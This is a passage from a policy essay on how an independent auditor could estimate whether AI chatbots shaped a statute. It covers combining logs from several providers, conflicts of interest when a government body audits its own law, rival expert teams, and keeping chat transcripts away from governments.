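The legislature and the provider would still decide what to do about the result, because weighing a missed influence against a false alarm is a political judgement that the auditor should not make. The majority that passed a law may not want to hear that a chatbot helped, so the rules could let a minority of members, say a quarter, demand a review.

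An invented example shows why the auditor has to combine records from several sources. Suppose the auditor investigates the clause that narrowed the reporting duty. Three providers search their logs and find the clause in conversations with the sponsor's aides on 3, 5 and 9 March, before the drafting office first received it on 12 March. This suggests that the clause came from the chatbots. But the sponsor's office also has a letter of 1 March in which a trade association proposed the same words, and an aide says that she read it before she opened a chatbot. The clause would therefore probably have been in the bill anyway. The association may have used a chatbot to write its letter, so the auditor asks the providers to search February's logs as well. Neither the drafting office nor any provider could have got this far with only its own records.

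An inquiry like this is slow and expensive, so it makes sense only for the few statutes that loosen rules on AI and fail a cheaper check. It would still miss a conversation on a private phone with a model that keeps no logs.

### When the auditor is part of the government

An auditor with no ties to the provider may still have a stake in the law. For example, if a legislature narrows a reporting duty, the agency that enforced it loses power and would prefer to find that AI was responsible. A ministry that sponsored the change would prefer to find that it wasn't. Either could get the result it prefers by its choice of baseline, without falsifying anything.

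The European Commission could easily be in this position. It supervises ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and also proposes EU legislation, including the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. If someone asked whether chatbots had influenced that amendment, the Commission would be helping to investigate its own proposal.

The simplest rule is that a body should not make the estimate if it proposed the statute, enforces it, or gains or loses power under it. An audit office from another state or country could make the estimate instead, though it may also have a conflict of interest, for instance if its government is competing for the same AI companies.

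Another option is to give the same data to two teams, one chosen by the statute's supporters and the other by its opponents. If they put the probability that the law depended on AI at 5 and 8 per cent, the public has good reason to believe them. If they say 2 and 40 per cent, both should publish their assumptions, so that others can find which assumption causes the gap.

The government should not receive the transcripts, whoever makes the estimate. A finding that AI shaped a law is already useful for attacking the people who voted for it. If a ministry could also read what its opponents' aides had asked a chatbot, it would have a reason to order an audit regardless of what it expected to find.
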